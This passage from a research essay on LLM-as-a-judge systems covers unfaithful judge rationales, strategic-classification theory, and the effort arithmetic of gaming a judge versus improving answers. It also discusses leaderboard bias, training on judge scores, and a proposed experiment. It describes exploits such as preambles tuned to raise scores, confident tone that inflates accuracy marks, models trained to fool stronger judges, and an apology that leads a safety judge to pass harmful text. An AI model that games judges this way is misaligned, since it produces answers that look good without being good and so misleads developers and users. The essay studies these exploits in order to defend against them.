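| Calderon and colleagues | A formula fitted to the judge's choices | Concepts in the writer's prompt | Win rate against plain answers | None |
| He and colleagues | A model's account of a reward model's scores | One behaviour, added or removed | Whether the scores rose and fell | None |
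| Gajcin and colleagues | Rules extracted from a guardrail's verdicts | Unrelated text, typing errors | Accuracy of the rules and the guardrail | Labels from the datasets |
| Alazraki and colleagues | None | Preambles trained on the judge's scores | The judge's scores | Human ratings, correct answers |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | None | The writer, trained on a rubric | Rubric scores | Three stronger judges, no people |
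| Li and colleagues | None | Poor answers, manipulated in 15 ways | Scores and choices | Automatic metrics, exact checks |

Only Arunkumar combined an explanation, a change based on it and an independent measure of success, and the decisions in that study came from fixed rules, not a judge. The evidence that rationales are unfaithful and the evidence that people can exploit judges therefore come from separate experiments, mostly with different judges. Together, they do not show whether judges with unfaithful rationales are easier to exploit.

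### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning theory about people who adapt to the rule that classifies them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant can then change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes a change only if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2. In the paper's example, a school selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success at school, so parents fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

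In this game, Jury aims to classify people as they were before they changed anything. This makes sense for the books, since buying them does not make a child a better pupil, but less sense for answers. If a writer learns that a judge rewards accuracy and then corrects two errors, the answer is better and the judge should give it a higher score.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate the two cases by cause and effect. Gaming raises the score but not the true quality, while improvement raises both. For a whole group of people, the improvement that a rule encourages is:

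improvement = average quality after people respond to the rule − average quality before

Their example is a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better engineers, the policy encourages improvement. If good engineers merely contribute more, an applicant does not become more skilled by contributing more. The company would see the same correlation between contributing and skill in both cases.

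Headings for each step of a solution raise the same problem. If writing out the steps helps a model catch its errors, a judge that rewards headings encourages better answers. If careful models merely tend to use headings, the judge encourages models to add them without improving their answers. This may be what happened when Alazraki and colleagues' preambles raised scores in maths but not the number of correct answers. Miller and colleagues prove that finding rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as finding out which features cause quality. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a judge does not identify those features, because it covers only what affects the score.

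Many cases of tailoring both improve the answer and exploit the judge. If a rewrite raises the judge's score by 1.2 points and an expert's rating by 0.3 on the same scale, a quarter of the gain in the judge's score is improvement and the rest is exploitation.

### What a unit of effort gains

Take the judge that gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and confident tone a weight of 0.3. Checking facts takes longer than deleting "perhaps", so let a point of accuracy cost four times the effort of a point of tone. One unit of effort then buys a quarter of a point of accuracy or a whole point of tone:

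gain through accuracy = 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.175

gain through tone = 0.3 × 1 = 0.30

The writer will polish the tone, although accuracy has more than twice the weight. If *w* is the weight on accuracy and 1 − *w* the weight on tone, fact-checking pays better only when:

w / 4 > 1 − w, which means w > 0.8

If improving accuracy took nine times as much effort as improving tone, accuracy's weight would have to exceed 0.9 for it to raise the score more per unit of effort. With the existing weights, accuracy does so only if it takes less than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as much effort as tone. Predicting how writers will respond therefore requires knowing how much effort each feature takes them, as well as a faithful explanation of the judge.

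A writer can raise the tone score only to its maximum of 10. An answer with 7 for accuracy and 5 for tone gets there after five units of effort, which lifts its overall score from 6.4 to 7.9. The writer will start to check facts only if they have effort left over.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives a general theory of such choices. In its main example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. Suppose a unit of effort adds 3 points to the test if spent cheating, 3 to the homework if spent copying, and 2 to each if spent studying. Cheating then raises the test score most, and copying raises the homework score most. But if each score counts for half of the final grade, studying adds 2 points to the grade, while cheating or copying adds only 1.5. If returns do not diminish, studying raises the grade most as long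 as the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

Fact-checking could raise the score more than polishing in the same way, if it also makes an answer sound more confident. If each unit of checking adds *t* points of tone, this happens when 0.175 + 0.3*t* > 0.3, or when *t* is above about 0.42. A developer can therefore encourage accuracy by rewarding several qualities that careful work produces together, without giving accuracy a weight of 0.8.

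No choice of weights helps if a trick raises every score the judge gives by more than the same effort spent on honest work would. Suppose the judge gives confident answers higher accuracy scores, so a unit of polishing adds 1 point to the tone score and 0.3 to the accuracy score. A unit of fact-checking adds only 0.25 to the accuracy score and nothing to tone. Polishing then raises the total score more under any weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a more complicated formula would not help either, provided that a higher score on one feature never lowers the total. The developer has to measure accuracy better, for example by checking claims against sources. Judges that mark unmet criteria as met, like those in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, may well have this problem, and new weights would not fix it.

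The theory assumes that writers know how their effort affects the score and direct it where it raises the score most. This is a strong assumption about people, but a training algorithm roughly behaves this way.

### Do unfaithful rationales hide biases from auditors?

The case for worrying about unfaithful rationales runs as follows:

1. Auditors look for a judge's biases by reading its rationales.
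2. Rationales often leave out features that change the verdict.
3. The auditors have no other evidence that would reveal those features.
4. Therefore, they miss some of the judge's biases.

The experiments with author labels support the claim about omissions, at least for judges from 2024 and 2025. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that an audit of rationales would miss much of the bias linked to an answer's supposed source. Such an audit could also raise false alarms, since Qwen3 235B often mentioned an author's ethnicity but showed almost no net preference.

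The best reply is that competent auditors do not rely on judges' explanations. They swap the labels and count how many verdicts change, which is how researchers found these biases. The method works just as well on a judge that gives no reasons.

This answers the worry for any bias that auditors think to test. However, they cannot swap a feature they have not thought of, and a faithful rationale could point them to it. Automatic methods can also suggest features, but the readable features that Wedgwood and colleagues found predicted only part of the judges' choices. A rejected applicant is worse off than an auditor because she usually has one verdict and one rationale and cannot run the judge again. The argument is therefore sound for reviews of single verdicts and for audits that consist of reading. For other audits, it is mainly a reason to run experiments instead of trusting the rationales.

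### Should a developer publish a faithful explanation?

The argument against publishing also has several steps:

1. A faithful explanation names the features that raise a judge's score.
2. Writers can add some of these features more cheaply than they can improve their answers.
3. Writers who know this will add them.
4. Without the explanation, they would not find these features as easily.
5. Therefore, publishing it increases exploitation.

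The effort calculation shows how this could happen. A writer who knows the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 polishes the tone, while one who believes the judge's false claim to reward only accuracy checks facts. An unfaithful explanation can therefore create better incentives than a faithful one, but only until writers compare their scores. After that, writers who still believe the explanation are at a disadvantage.

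The weakest step is the assumption that secrecy works. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a rule can leak, and that outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. Alazraki and colleagues' program found a way to raise scores using only the scores themselves.

Secrecy can even make the judge less accurate, according to Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. They define the price of opacity as:

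price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess of the rule − error when people respond to the real rule

If writers slightly misunderstand the pass mark, a judge can reject many deserving answers. Suppose untailored scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, answers that score at least 6 deserve to pass, and tailoring can add up to one point, so the developer sets the pass mark at 7. If writers know the mark, all the deserving answers can reach it and no others can, so the judge makes no errors. But if writers think the mark is 6.9, they raise answers between 6 and 6.9 only to 6.9, and leave those between 6.9 and 7 untailored. All of these answers fail. Only 1% of untailored scores fall between the two marks, but the judge unfairly rejects 10% of answers. Overestimating the mark by the same amount does less harm here. If writers think it is 7.1, they give up only on answers between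 6 and 6.1, which then fail.

Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative, because people's mistaken guesses sometimes cancel out the rule's own errors. Their result also concerns a rule that already allows for tailoring, as the pass mark of 7 does. Few LLM judges do this, and many give scores without a pass mark. The theory therefore supports making a judge robust and then explaining it, but not publishing the weaknesses of a judge that is easy to exploit. Hardt and colleagues also accept that some rules may work well only if they stay secret.

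Secrecy also affects people unequally. In Ghalme and colleagues' experiments on loan data, it disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from. Kleinberg and Raghavan also warn of a divide between insiders who know how a system works and outsiders who don't. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this research to people who only partly know the rule or the effects of their efforts.

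A developer could reasonably publish the criteria that are hard to fake and fix the others before describing them. Releasing the judge's exact model and prompt is more dangerous than describing its criteria, because anyone with the model and prompt can test thousands of drafts in private.

### Leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks models, so an error that affects every entry equally does little damage. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges. The judge's design rarely changed how accurately it marked answers as right or wrong, but it did affect the judge's leniency. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. The researchers conclude that judges are broadly trustworthy in aggregate. The shifts in leniency matter less within a leaderboard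 that uses the same judge, prompt and scale for every entry, but they make it unsafe to compare scores between leaderboards with different designs.

Tailoring, however, helps only the entries that use it. With GPT-4o as the judge in Judge Hack, tailored answers scored 7 to 19 points above an even split with plain ones. On a leaderboard with a similar judge, a lead of that size could come from tailoring alone. Some entries may also fit the judge unintentionally. Chehbouni and colleagues describe "preference leakage", a bias that arises when the model that produced an entry's training data is closely related to the judge. The bias grows with the similarity between the two models and is especially common on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Organisers should therefore choose a judge unrelated to the entrants, or at least report how the ranking changes with a judge from another family.

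They should also test the version of a model that the public can use. If a developer adds a preamble only for the benchmark, the answers may really be better, and then the judge is right to score them higher. The ranking still misleads customers, who will get the model without the preamble. Hardt and colleagues' rule of judging contestants as they were before the change makes more sense here than for single answers.

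Agreement with human votes is weaker evidence of a judge's quality than it appears. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore score fairly well on these sets without assessing quality. Controls can also backfire. For example, RewardBench was designed to rule out a preference for length by ensuring that correct answers were not longer than wrong ones, but the shorter answer is now correct in 59.7% of pairs.

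The paper tests whether judges stay stable under surface edits and whether they respond to real changes, because a judge that always gives the same verdict would be stable but useless. Human annotators decided which edits should matter. The paper applies this test to scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. All seven judges were better at detecting claims that had been broadened ("all basins" instead of "this basin") than claims that had been made more emphatic, by an average of 12 percentage points. This suggests that a writer is less likely to be caught overstating the strength of a finding than its scope, so an organiser who wants to catch overly emphatic claims should test for them directly.

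### Training on judge scores

Withholding an explanation gives no protection in training, because the algorithm reinforces whatever raises an answer's score. Wang and colleagues' model usually found the hidden bonus without a description of it. Before training, the developer should therefore look for features that are easy to produce and raise the score without raising quality. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that adding an apology to an unsafe prompt can lead a safety judge to call it harmless. A model trained on such a judge's scores might learn to apologise and still produce harmful text.

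During training, the developer needs a measure of quality that isn't part of the reward. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that using judges to create data, give rewards and evaluate the result blurs the distinction between training and testing. A separate, stronger judge can reveal a decline, but Liu and colleagues' models learned to fool stronger judges too, so people should also rate some answers. They could compare answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version, without knowing which is which. With 100 pairs and no ties, at least 61 would have to favour the earlier version for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A sample of this size will detect a collapse in quality but can easily miss a slow decline.

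### Decisions about people

When a judge assesses people, each wrong verdict harms someone, so good average performance is not enough. Chehbouni and colleagues note that few studies have tested whether LLM judges reproduce patterns of discrimination, and they want more research before anyone uses judges where the stakes are high. The most direct check is Arcuschin and colleagues' method of changing one personal attribute at a time, and reading the judge's rationales cannot replace it.

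The explanation needs its own test. Arunkumar notes that data-protection law calls for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and that researchers on recourse also want people to learn what they could change to get a different decision. Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the decision rules and checking whether acting on them changes the decision. When the rules are exact, a program can make the decision and find the reasons, and a language model need only put them into words. An LLM judge has no such rules, so the nearest equivalent is to correct the fault its rationale names and rerun the judge several times, because verdicts can vary by chance.

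Sometimes no useful advice exists. In Arunkumar's versions of the rules for food assistance and student aid, some combinations of facts gave several reasons for denial. In 45% of those combinations for food assistance and 70% for student aid, the person had no reasonable way to get the same request approved. An honest explanation would include this.

Incentives can do harm even when nobody is gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's example of a tool that estimates risks to children partly from a family's use of public services, such as food stamps. Parents might avoid help they need so as not to look like a risk. Measures against gaming can also do harm. If a developer raises the pass mark to offset tailoring, a qualified applicant who writes plainly and has never heard of the judge may fail. Treating every applicant who learns to sound confident as a cheat is also unfair.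 Miller and colleagues point to research that regards gaming as a sometimes legitimate way for people to gain some control over the rules that govern them.

### An experiment to join the two questions

A larger version of Judge Hack could test whether a judge's explanations are faithful and whether writers can exploit it. For each question, the same model would write four answers:

- one written to the four concepts with the largest weights in a formula fitted to the judge's choices;
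- one written to the four criteria that the judge cites most often in its rationales;
- one written to four random concepts;
- a plain answer with no list.

Researchers should derive the formula and the stated criteria from the same verdicts, separate from the test questions, so that both describe the judge under the same prompt. The random concepts should come from the same pool as the extracted ones. In Judge Hack, the random set contained only domain-specific concepts, while the extracted set could also include general ones. If the extracted and stated lists largely overlap, researchers cannot separate their effects and should pick another judge. They also need to measure how much more of each concept the tailored answers contain.

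The judge would compare each of the three guided answers with the plain one, in both orders. Experts in the subject would compare the same pairs without knowing how the writer had produced each answer or which one the judge had chosen. They would need time to check facts, and another panel of language models could not replace them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, stresses that LLM judges can agree with each other without agreeing with experts, and that researchers must decide before an expert check how they will sample and measure agreement.

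The main result for each kind of guided answer would be:

exploitation gap = judge's win rate − experts' win rate

With about 770 questions, the margin of error for this gap would be 5 points if the judge's and the experts' choices were unrelated, and smaller if they tended to agree. Three comparisons per question and three experts per comparison would require about 6,900 expert ratings, which would be by far the largest expense.

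| Judge's choices | Experts' choices | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted concepts beat stated criteria | No gain over plain answers | The rationales are a poor guide to the judge, and the formula helps writers exploit it |
| Extracted concepts beat stated criteria | Same order as the judge | The rationales omit something the judge rewards, but it is real quality |
| Both do equally well and beat random concepts | No gain over plain answers | The rationales are a good enough guide for writers to exploit the judge |
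| Both do equally well and beat random concepts | Both beat plain answers by as much | Tailoring improves the answers, so publishing the criteria does little harm |
| Stated criteria beat extracted concepts | Any | The judge's own account is a better guide than the formula |
| All three lists do equally well | Any | The choice of concepts makes no difference, so the test favours neither explanation |

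If the experts preferred the plain answers while the judge preferred the tailored ones, the writers would have overdone something the judge rewards. Equal win rates can hide disagreements about individual answers, so the researchers should also report how often the judge and the experts disagree on the same pair, and compare that with how often the experts disagree with each other.
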